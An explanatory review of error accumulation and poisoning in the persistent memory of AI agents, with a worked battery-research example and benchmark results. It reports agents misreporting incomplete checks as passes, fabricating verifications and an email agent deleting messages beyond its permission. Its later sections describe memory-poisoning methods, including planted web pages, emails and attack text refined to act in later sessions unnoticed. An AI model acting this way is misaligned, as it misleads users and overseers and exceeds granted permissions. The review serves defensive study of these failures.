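# Error accumulation and correction in the persistent memory of long-running AI agents

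## What an agent's persistent memory is, and how an entry in it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it calls software tools, reads the results and chooses the next step, until it finishes or gives up. Companies now run such agents on software projects, customer cases and scientific research that take days or weeks, far longer than a single session. The model retains none of that work, because its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one job to the next, and its context window, the text it can take in at one time, starts afresh in each session. Anything the agent will need in a later session therefore has to be stored outside the model, usually as text in files or a database. That text is the agent's persistent memory, and an entry is one item in it, such as a fact, summary, rule or verdict.

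An agent that reads an entry in a later session may never go back to the log, document or measurement behind it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) notes that in later tasks an agent may treat a stored entry as an established fact and combine it with others to draw new conclusions. If the entry is wrong, those conclusions are suspect too.

### Why the memory sits outside the model

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for a week. Without memory, the assistant has to map the same folders again each Monday and may retry the fix that broke the build the previous Friday. A longer context window does not solve this. Du reports that task completion on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent with only a long context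 replaced one with active memory. Developers could instead train new facts into the weights, but each fact would need separate fine-tuning.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a simple persistent memory. It is a directory of text files that the model can create, read, edit, rename and delete by issuing commands, which the developer's application carries out. A standing instruction tells the model to look at the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might be lost at any moment. For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log that the model reads at the start of each session and updates at the end.

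The most literal form of memory is the raw log, which holds every message, tool call and tool output in order. Agents also store extracted facts, summaries, and learned rules for handling particular kinds of task. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) arranges these forms by their distance from the original events. A log entry corresponds to one run of the agent. A reflection comments on that run and is stored as a separate entry, and a rule condenses many runs into one instruction.

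A raw record preserves what the agent observed or did, without interpretation. A derived entry is one the agent infers from raw records or other entries. Du gives a harmless example of a derived entry, in which a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent turns the three corrections into a stored preference for DD/MM/YYYY.

Agents cannot rely on raw records alone in the long run, because the records grow without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) concede this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, though they argue that agents should keep more of them. Agents therefore need consolidation, which rewrites several records or entries into a shorter summary, lesson or rule and introduces errors of its own. Compaction does something similar within one long session, when software replaces the older part of the conversation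 with a summary as it nears the limit of the context window. Anthropic advises developers to pair compaction with memory files, which hold the information that must not be lost in summarising.

A knowledge graph stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links, so a query can follow a chain of links, for example from a software library to the key that signs it. Several agents can also share one store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, and per-user stores that they can also change.

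### Writing, managing, reading

All these forms of memory follow the same cycle. The agent, or a second model working for it, writes information from a session to the store, either during the session or at its end. Software or a model then merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries that seem useless. When the next session begins, the system searches the store and puts some of the entries in the prompt before the task.

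Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning (attacks that cause an agent to store a false or harmful entry), write the cycle as two functions. After session t the store is

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, trajectory_t)

The trajectory is everything that happened in the session: the task, the agent's actions, what the tools returned and the final answer. The update U stands for all the writing and managing, and the store begins empty. The next session reads

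c = ρ(M_t, task)

Here ρ is the retrieval function and c is the text it returns, which the model sees together with the task.

These two lines form a loop. The retrieved text influences what the agent does, the agent's actions make up the next trajectory, and U turns that trajectory into new entries. Du concludes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". In principle the managing half of U should catch such a write, but in many current systems it hardly exists. *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the computing load these systems produce, reports that entries often pile up with no policy for freshness or pruning.

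Retrieval is most often a search by similarity. A neural network called an embedding model converts every entry m into a vector e(m), a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. It converts the task x in the same way. The search then returns the k entries with the highest score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

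sim(m, x) = e(m) · e(x) / (|e(m)| |e(x)|)

This formula does not include an entry's age, source or truth. A false statement about a dataset can be as close to a question about that dataset as a true one. Luo and colleagues make the same point about outdated knowledge, which often fails without visible signs because its wording is still relevant to the question.

Ranking memories by similarity can also miss connections between them. In their StateGraph paper, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that two statements about the same meeting may be independent, while a scheduling commitment may depend on a travel fact that shares no words with it. Some systems therefore use other signals as well. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a town with 25 characters, ranked memories by similarity, recency and an importance score that the agents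 assigned themselves. Ranking by recency helps against old entries but not against recent false ones.

Stores also differ in what U may do to existing entries. An append-only store adds entries but never changes or deletes them, whereas an overwriting store replaces old versions with new ones. *Platform*, a migration guide from Mem0, a company that sells memory as a service, documents a switch from overwriting to append-only. The old algorithm could add, update and delete entries. The new one only adds them, so when a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store holds both facts, each with its place in time. The new algorithm also stores the agent's own statements, which the old one often ignored, and gives them the same weight as the user's. Mem0 reports that the redesign as a whole raised its score on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6.

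Overwriting an entry destroys the evidence an investigator would need to trace how an error arose. Appending leaves the old version where a search can find it, and models do not always pick the newer one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models four numbered statements per question and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete statement took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The drop may well be smaller for the strongest current models and for ordinary facts, because these models are small and the obsolete statements often agreed with common knowledge (for example, that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*) while the updates contradicted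 it.

*Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) sensibly recommends keeping historical evidence in an append-only store, because its origin must stay traceable, and replacing old procedures with current ones, because the agent needs the best known version.

### A research agent and its five entries

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of error. A research agent studies an additive for battery cells and stores five entries over several weeks.

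| Entry | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| D (dataset) | Capacity of 240 cells over 500 charging cycles, with temperatures | the laboratory's measurements |
| Q (verdict) | D passed quality control | D |
| R (result) | Cells with the additive keep 8% more capacity | D, which the agent used because of Q |
| H (hypothesis) | The additive slows the growth of a film that uses up lithium | R |
| P (plan) | Twelve further experiments on that film | H |

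In session 20, the laboratory that supplied D reports that one of its temperature chambers gave wrong readings and that half of the cells ran ten degrees hotter than the table shows, so D is faulty. Of the five entries, the laboratory mentions only D.

### Four kinds of wrong entry

An entry may be false when the agent writes it. For example, a checking script might crash after the first of six files, and the agent might record a pass anyway. Such an entry never had support, and the remedy is to correct or remove it.

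To measure how common unsupported entries are, Liu and Zhao compared 400 unedited memory writes, based on two collections of long conversations, with the conversation preceding each write. Between 17% and 21% remained unsupported even after a search of the wider history for evidence that the entry had not cited. An entry can fail this test even if each of its parts is true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, the job, and the causal link between them. The figure is only a rough guide to how many entries are false, because an unsupported entry may still be true and language models did the labelling.

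Other entries are true at first and then go out of date. A note that D is the laboratory's newest release, for example, becomes false when the laboratory publishes another. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which the newer observation never contradicts the old entry outright. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best of the models they tested in the spring of 2026 answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The store should keep the Seattle entry as history rather than delete it, since the user did live there, but stop returning it as the current address.

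R can be wrong in a different way. Suppose that D covers one type of cell, and the agent writes down the rule that the additive prolongs the life of lithium batteries. That rule is broader than its evidence, so it may hold for the cells in the table but be wrong for the next project. Zhang and colleagues saw this when agents distilled lessons from their own runs. The rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson holds, and the rule then interferes with related tasks. Correcting such an entry means restoring those conditions, which is hard unless the store still holds the raw records.

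The misreading chamber produces the fourth kind of error, which is the hardest to see. Q correctly records that the check ran and that D passed. R correctly reports the result of computing from D, and H and P were reasonable given R. Yet the agent should no longer act on any of them, because a premise they share has failed. *TRACE* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a travel recommendation may remain historically correct after the traveller changes the destination, but no longer holds for the trip.

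Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, built a benchmark around this kind of failure. One of its three domains is a research pipeline of datasets, protocols, analyses and papers. Their definition of a sound object is recursive. A version v passes at time t if its own conclusion stands and if everything on which it directly rests (u_1 to u_n) passes too:

pass_t(v) = own_t(v) ∧ pass_t(u_1) ∧ … ∧ pass_t(u_n)

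So one failure at the root invalidates every object that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the simulated histories, an agent that stored facts separately published 62% of the objects invalidated by an upstream failure, each time relying on a record that was accurate when the agent made it. When the retrieved text didn't mention the failed premise and the agent decided from memory alone, it published 645 of 657 such objects.

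In most of that benchmark's cases, the premise itself changes, as when an issuer revokes a signing key. In the battery case, D was faulty all along, and only the agent's information changes. Whether the entry is false then depends on its wording. "D is sound" was false from the first day, but "D passed quality control" is still true, though it is no longer a reason to trust R. An agent therefore has a better starting point if it records the check, with its date and scope, rather than the conclusion.

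Memory systems have begun to mark some of these differences. StateGraph, built by Wang and colleagues, follows dependency edges (stored links showing that one entry depends on another) and gives each entry one of five statuses: current, stale, uncertain, historical or needs-recompute. The last is for a conclusion whose inputs have changed, such as R. The scheme has no separate status for an entry that was false from the start or too broad, presumably because it is designed to handle change.

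### How such an error differs from a wrong answer or a fault in the weights

A wrong sentence in a single answer can do plenty of harm, but *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that an agent that resets between tasks discards its mistakes along with everything else, so a designer can reason about safety one episode at a time. Persistent memory rules this out, because a false entry can return in any session whose task resembles it, and the agent may build on it each time. Filtering the current prompt does not help, since the error is already in memory.

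An error in a model's weights also recurs, and it is much harder to find and correct. Du asks where in the weights a user's birthday is stored. Methods for making a model forget one fact are still immature, and correcting a fact requires more training. An entry in a memory store, by contrast, is a line of text that a person can read, search for and change with one command. In Anthropic's shared stores, a log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. But this helps only with an entry that someone thinks to check. Deleting D after the laboratory's message, for example, leaves R, H and P unchanged.

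## How agents write false entries without an attacker

In the battery example so far, the verdict Q was accurate when the agent wrote it, because the check covered all of D and D passed. Q would be false from the start if the agent wrote it after an incomplete check. Suppose D comes in six files of 40 cells each. The checking script finds no missing cycles or impossible values in the first file and prints a pass, but it runs out of memory and stops while loading the second. The agent's log, a raw record, contains both the pass and the error message, so an accurate entry would be "checked file 1 of 6 (40 of 240 cells), found no fault, script stopped at file 2". Instead, the agent stores "D passed quality control", and in later sessions it computes with all 240 cells.

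An error like this can arise at several points between the script's output and the memory entry, even when nobody has tampered with the store. The remedy depends on where the error arose.

### From the tool's output to the entry

An agent may misread output, for example by taking a pass for one file as the result for the whole dataset. It may also report a check that it never finished. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find the earliest fault in each. In 10 runs, an agent had misread or dropped an observation. In 25, an agent had made something up, such as a lookup result or a verification it never performed. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed,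 but agents acted on it in only seven. A Claude model labelled the runs, and no human checked the labels. Each run was a single task, so the results show what agents report during a session, not what they store afterwards.

The agent may also record someone else's claim as its own finding, for example when the laboratory's release notes describe D as checked. Something similar happens in conversation when an assistant makes a suggestion, the user ignores it, and the memory system stores it as the user's wish. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of histories that differ only in whether the user accepted or ignored a proposal, such as declining future sales pitches. A correct agent acts on the accepted proposal and asks first about the ignored one. No combination of the four memory systems and four models tested got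 both cases right in more than 23% of pairs. Writing to memory is only part of the problem, since models that read the full history got at most 14% of pairs right. Remembering more of the proposals made things worse. When the experimenters supplied the proposals without the user's reaction, Alibaba's Qwen model with Mem0 carried out 53% of the ignored ones, up from 26%.

Agents can also confuse people or things that share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) describes a single memory store built from ten conversations, in which some speakers had the same name. Of the prompts for questions about those speakers, 54% contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced that to 30%. A research agent could similarly confuse two releases of a dataset that have the same name.

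Even if the agent notes that D "looks fine so far", the store may drop the hedge. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) fed tentative remarks about a user's access rights to Mem0 and to LangMem, another memory product. Both rewrote the remarks as flat facts every time, while a store that kept each turn word for word never did. In Mem0, a passing mention of Alice's promotion became "Alice's clearance is admin". Given the flat statement, all five models tested wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. Adding "probably" to the sentence lowered the rate to between 0 and 40%. A forged reference to a "system of record" made no difference, so the models were responding to confident phrasing and hardly to the source.

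An agent can wrongly grant requests even when no attacker has planted a remark in its memory. When Alice's role ended in a session that never reached the memory store, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem, though Kwon tested only 16 requests for each product. Marking the entry "unverified" afterwards is a weak substitute for keeping the original wording, since the label had no effect on two of the five models in the access task.

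The script's crash can also produce a false entry, such as "the script cannot read D's later files", which was true on one machine on one afternoon. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that an agent that has stored "API X failed" becomes less likely to try the API again, and so misses the observation that would contradict the entry. Recording the date and the error message would help. The paper's remedy is to store several candidate conclusions with probabilities.

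Finally, an agent may store an inference as though it had observed it. In a simulated conversation described by Liu and Zhao, a user named Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy, and a separate passage mentions Brown's supportive social circle. In the stored memory, Brown is actively building the academy with that circle's support. The conversation provides some basis for each part of this entry but does not support the combination.

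### Testing an entry against the history

DerivAudit, the framework with which Liu and Zhao audited their 400 memory writes, sets a requirement that both Brown's academy and the verdict on D fail. The interaction history available at the time of writing must support the full meaning of the entry. To apply this, the auditors break an entry m into a set O(m) of claims, relations and qualifications, all of which have to hold. Given evidence E,

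Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every o in O(m), and 0 otherwise

"D passed quality control" needs evidence that the script ran, covered all of D, and found no fault. The log shows that the script ran and found no fault in 40 cells, but it also shows that the script did not cover all of D, so Y = 0.

The requirement is about how an entry was derived, so an entry can meet it and still mislead. If the script had checked all six files, Q would have passed the audit even though the temperature chamber was misreading and had spoiled the data.

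Memory systems often attach citations to an entry, but these can omit evidence that belongs in E. In the two collections that Liu and Zhao used, the citations were insufficient for 42.5% and 51% of entries. The auditors then searched the earlier history and added as many as twelve passages. They excluded anything later than the write and did not count older memories as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same history. The search found adequate support for about 60% of the poorly cited entries, so a checker that reads only the citations would reject many entries that the history supports.

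Reading more of the history creates another difficulty, which Liu and Zhao call the distributed-evidence paradox, though it is more a trade-off than a logical paradox. Sound entries often combine facts from several sessions, so a checker has to accept such combinations. But when plausible facts are scattered through the history, checkers also tend to accept combinations that the history never established. For example, the log of a busy week might contain a successful start of the script, a pass, and a line closing the task. All three can be true and together look like a completed check, even if the check was never completed.

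To isolate the effect, the researchers built 70 families of four examples, with valid and invalid entries whose evidence was either in one place or spread across several. When the evidence was spread out, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B caught 8.6% of the invalid entries if it judged each entry as a whole and 11.4% if it judged the claims separately. Text length does not seem to explain these low rates, because acceptance of invalid entries fell from 65–88% to 0–10% when the researchers replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages.

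The checkers did little better on real entries. Of 391 entries with a settled label, the history supported 313 but not the other 78. Three open-weight models, each using three checking methods, accepted 59% to 90% of the unsupported entries. Google's Gemma accepted the fewest when checking claim by claim, but Meta's Llama accepted more that way than when checking the citations alone.

Stricter checks can also keep out sound entries. When Liu and Zhao asked Gemma to confirm four extra details, all of them true, the share of sound entries it accepted fell from 93% to 3%. This loss matters because, in controlled tests on questions that depended on one memory, removing that memory raised the failure rate by 93 points or more, at least as much as distorting it did. Stronger models than these may screen entries better, but an agent that only makes its checks stricter could end up storing very little.

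### Extraction, updating and answering

An entry can also be correct when written and become wrong at the next update. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for memory systems, therefore scores three stages separately. Extraction turns a conversation into entries, updating changes them when the facts change, and question answering retrieves and uses them. The test has about 30,000 rounds of dialogue with 20 simulated users, with 14,948 annotated facts and 3,467 questions. In some of the dialogue, the assistant mentions something false as bait and the user does not react. After each session, GPT-4o compares the system's entries with the annotations.

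Two newer systems have been tested on the same benchmark. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a model to write memory with the help of a verifier that inspects each change. MOSAIC, the system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), checks for contradictions before it stores anything. The table gives percentages on the shorter version of HaluMem, using the versions of Mem0 and MemOS tested in the original study.

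| System | Facts extracted | Accuracy of entries | Updates correct | Updates false | Updates missed | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| *TRUSTMEM* | 56.7 | – | 46.8 | – | 48.6 | – |
| MOSAIC | 83.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 2.9 | 41.4 | 73.1 |

The most common fault in updating is omission. When a system misses an update, the store keeps returning an entry that was true when written but is now false. The very low rates of false updates may partly reflect missed facts, because a system that never extracted the original fact has nothing to update. MOSAIC extracts more and answers better than the older systems, but makes several times as many false updates. This comparison is rough because MOSAIC ran on a newer language model than the older systems, whose scores come from the 2025 study.

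The results with the bait show how hard it is for a memory system to extract the facts it should store while ignoring false remarks. MemOS extracted the most facts of the original systems but ignored only 45% of the false remarks. Memobase ignored 81% of them but extracted just 15% of the facts it should have stored.

These scores count errors at each stage but don't show how many wrong answers those errors cause. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) took the 467 failures of a small system for text and images and replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version, to see which replacement corrected the answer. Most of the 394 failures they could trace did not come from a bad entry. Retrieval accounted for 34% and the answering model for 38%, compared with 18% for writing entries and 10% for updating them.

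Bad entries persist, though. When Jiang and colleagues planted a wrong value in 133 cases, 80% of the values were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The planted errors raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over harmless edits, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered record as evidence. The increase was 68 points when no other record held the fact and 10 points when one did. An agent that keeps the script's log alongside Q is therefore better off than one that keeps only Q, provided it retrieves both.

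Identifying the step that caused a failure is difficult, even when the correct answer is known. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 160 failures from four memory systems, and human annotators marked the operation that caused each one. GPT-5.4 identified that operation in at best 46% of cases when given the execution records and the correct answer.

*Conversational Hallucination Drift*, by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, divides memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. In its tests, omission meant that the model admitted it could not find the answer, while confabulation meant that it made up an answer even when the correct one was already in the prompt. Better retrieval can reduce omission but not confabulation. Confabulation is also more dangerous for a persistent memory, because the agent may save its invented answer as a new entry.

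### Permissions that nobody gave

Q works rather like a permission, since the agent uses D because Q clears it. Memory also holds actual permissions, and errors in those lead directly to action. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when software compacted its context. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

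The benchmark EAL-Bench separates writing a false entry from acting on it. One model, the writer, turns an organisation's history into memory. A second, the executor, sees only that memory and a request. Ordinary code computes a hidden ledger from the valid approvals, and this ledger determines what the executor may do. In one case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, then later narrows this to lunches. A purchasing database, which has no authority to grant permissions, then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies that category into the permission, and the executor orders refreshments.

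The benchmark calls a permission false when memory allows an action a that the ledger forbids. If F = 1 marks a false permission and G = 1 marks an executor that carries out a, then among forbidden requests

P(F = 1 and G = 1) = P(F = 1) × P(G = 1 | F = 1)

Seven writer agents handled cases in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When they updated structured records block by block, without rereading the earlier history, the probability of a faulty memory reached 45.4%. Executors given a faulty memory took the forbidden action 99.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the executors took that action in 1 of 390 trials. They had been following their memory, so even a more cautious or better-trained executor would have had little evidence that the action was forbidden.

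Block-by-block updating was the main cause of the errors. It led to unauthorised actions on 27.7% of forbidden requests on average, compared with 0.8% when the writer saw the whole history at once. Under the same updating, free text had a lower rate than structured records, at 14.9%, so the structure made errors easier to inspect but did not prevent them.

In procurement and finance, writers mostly mistook someone's restatement of an old permission for a new grant. In cybersecurity, the usual fault was that a legitimate change failed to save, for example because the writer produced a malformed record, so the old permission stayed in force. Writers also misread the agent's own activity. When the researchers fed the executor's log back into the history, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral text. This feedback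 mainly harmed legitimate work, which dropped 14.3 points below the control after three rounds.

Cerruti and colleagues tried several safeguards. Source filtering deletes a permission unless every source it cites is valid and had the authority to grant it. With event-based memory, the writer reports only what changed, and ordinary code does the bookkeeping. Rebuilding discards the memory every three blocks and reconstructs it from the full history. A written instruction tells the writer to record only what an authorised approver granted.

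| Safeguard | Unauthorised actions taken | Legitimate actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Source filtering | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Event-based memory | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Rebuilding every three blocks | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |
| Instruction to the writer | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |

The starting points differ because the figures for source filtering and event-based memory pool all requests, while the other two give the three domains equal weight. Source filtering also deletes valid permissions that happen to cite a colleague, so in finance it left only 28% of legitimate actions possible. Event-based memory left 24%. The instruction appears to have little downside on average, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writers produced more malformed records.

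Rebuilding works best, but it requires the writer to read up to three times as much text, and its benefit fades quickly. In a smaller test on procurement, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading restatements, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The cases are synthetic and full of such restatements, so these rates are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a deployed agent would go wrong.

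Source filtering would not have caught the false verdict on D, because Q cites a real log from a script that was authorized to check the data. The error is that Q gives a verdict on all of D when the script had checked only one of its six files. Source filtering also missed errors of this kind in EAL-Bench, where 5.4% of forbidden requests still had a false permission after filtering. If the agent has kept the log, rebuilding Q from it could recover the words "file 1 of 6".

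## How attackers plant false entries

The false verdict on D came from a crashed script and a careless note, but someone could also plant one deliberately. Suppose a company that sells the additive publishes a web page falsely claiming that an independent laboratory checked D and found no fault. The agent reads the page in session 8 while looking for something else, and stores the claim. In session 15, it searches its memory to decide whether D is fit to use, finds the claim, and computes R from faulty data. The company never had access to the memory and did not need to know when the agent would consult it.

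Planting false entries in an agent's memory is called memory poisoning. It grew out of prompt injection, an older attack that hides instructions in a document so that a model reading the document follows them.

### Writing, retrieving, acting

For the company's page to do its work, the agent has to write the false entry, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The chance of success is a product:

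P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve | write) × P(act | write and retrieve)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that an agent reading the page stores the claim 80% of the time, that a search returns the entry in half of the later sessions about D, and that the agent relies on it in 60% of those. The chance of success in any one later session is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The entry stays in the store, however. If ten such sessions are independent of one another, the chance that it misleads the agent at least once is

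0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.6)^10) ≈ 0.78

A prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the model's context, so the attacker has to get it there every time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

The delay also makes the attack harder to notice. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues put one piece of attack text into a tool result, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. When they refined the text to affect later sessions, an agent using the memory system Graphiti obeyed it immediately in 4% of runs and in a later session in 30%. Someone who reviewed only the session where the agent read the text would usually have seen nothing wrong. With unrefined text, the figures were 23% and 25%.

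Text written for an immediate effect also works poorly as a false memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) gave five kinds of agent a prompt injection from a standard benchmark. The agents stored it about as often as text designed for poisoning, but it changed their later behaviour in at most 17% of cases, mainly because searches seldom returned it. Attackers therefore also have to write false memories that searches will return. Torres and colleagues and a second group, discussed below, did this without seeing the memory store, by rewording their false memories to be more similar, on average, to questions a user would probably ask.

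### Routes into the store

Early demonstrations assumed that the attacker had considerable access to the agent. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker writes directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA (2025), the attacker only needs to query the agent, and the queries lead it to carry out a harmful plan and save that plan for reuse. Torres and colleagues consider both attacks unrealistic for a personal assistant, since the attacker would need the user's credentials. This objection is weaker for an agent that serves many people from one shared memory, because any of them can query it.

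More recent work assumes that the attacker controls only something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Torres and colleagues sent office assistants false information by email and calendar invitation, such as a notice that a colleague's address had changed. Across five memory designs and four language models, the agents stored about 98% of the messages and later acted on about 60%. ExpeL was the least susceptible design, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. It presents memories as examples of past attempts, which the model seems to rely on less than stated facts.

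The text an attacker has to write depends on what triggers the agent to save to memory. Dash and colleagues distinguish four triggers. An agent may save text when it is instructed to, when a standing rule in its prompt requires it to keep whatever seems relevant, when compaction summarises a long session, or when it turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes built around these triggers. The table gives results for two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. "Written" is the percentage of cases in which the false entry reached the store, and "used" is the percentage of written entries that then influenced a related task in a new session.

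| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: written | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to save something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect after a common reply from the user | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repetition | A claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
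| Plausible fact | A false statement that looks worth keeping | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Corrupted procedure | A task with a harmful step that the agent saves as a skill | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |

The benchmark's average attack success of 50.46% measures only writes to memory. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and copies its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, so retrieval is automatic, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The company's claim about D would count as a plausible fact, and OpenClaw stored plausible facts in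 8% of cases, compared with 65% for HERMES.

An agent that saves and recalls freely is also more useful on long projects, so developers would lose some of that usefulness if they made their agents save and recall as little as OpenClaw does. The rates are less certain than the difference between the agents, because for email, chat and web pages, Dash and colleagues pasted the attack text next to the user's request and labelled it as untrusted data. A deployed agent would receive that text through a tool.

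### Fabricated memories in current assistants

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) tested the same kind of attack on six much stronger models. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and tries to make the assistant store a false memory about that user. The tests used 700 pairs of documents and false memories, and the documents included news articles, court filings and code. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or persona, and 200 were meant to change how an agent uses its tools, such as where it uploads files.

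For the later stages, they stored 400 of the false memories alongside harmless ones and began a new session without the document. A separate model chose which memories to show the assistant. The table gives percentages for assistants that write their own memories. The retrieval and action columns cover memories about tool use, in tasks related to the false memory.

| Model | Preference memories written | Action memories written | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
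|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

Once retrieved, false preference memories had a weaker effect than false action memories, shaping the conversation in 42% to 85% of related sessions. In unrelated sessions, the search returned false preference memories in only 3% to 8% of cases and false action memories in only 13% to 18%. A false claim about a topic is therefore dangerous mainly when the agent is working on that topic, which is also when the claim looks most like useful background.

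Multiplying across a row gives only a rough estimate of overall success, because the later stages used the same 400 memories for every model, including those it would never have written. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages properly, attacks on related tasks succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model.

Claude's low rate of storing false action memories seems to come partly from training, since it often explicitly refused to store them and stayed fairly resistant in other companies' set-ups. But the software around the model also matters a lot. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when it used the document layout and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant. Using a separate memory manager, which reads the conversation and selects what to keep, cut the rate of storing false preferences from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5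 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude.

The attacks also worked on real products. The researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web version of each assistant, and 24 succeeded on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the counts do not give a success rate for attacks in general.

### The same false entry over many sessions

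MemoryDojo runs the agent through sequences of up to 60 tasks, because a single follow-up session cannot show how long a false entry lasts. All tasks in a run come from one field, which is office work, travel, banking or team chat. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems on GPT-5.6-Luna: Mem0; Graphiti, which stores facts as a knowledge graph; A-MEM, which links notes; Letta, which always keeps a core summary in the prompt; and Memora, which links extracted facts to the original episodes. In each cell below, the first percentage is for plain attack text and the second is for text that another model had refined through repeated trials.

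| Memory system | Runs in which the entry was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
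| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |

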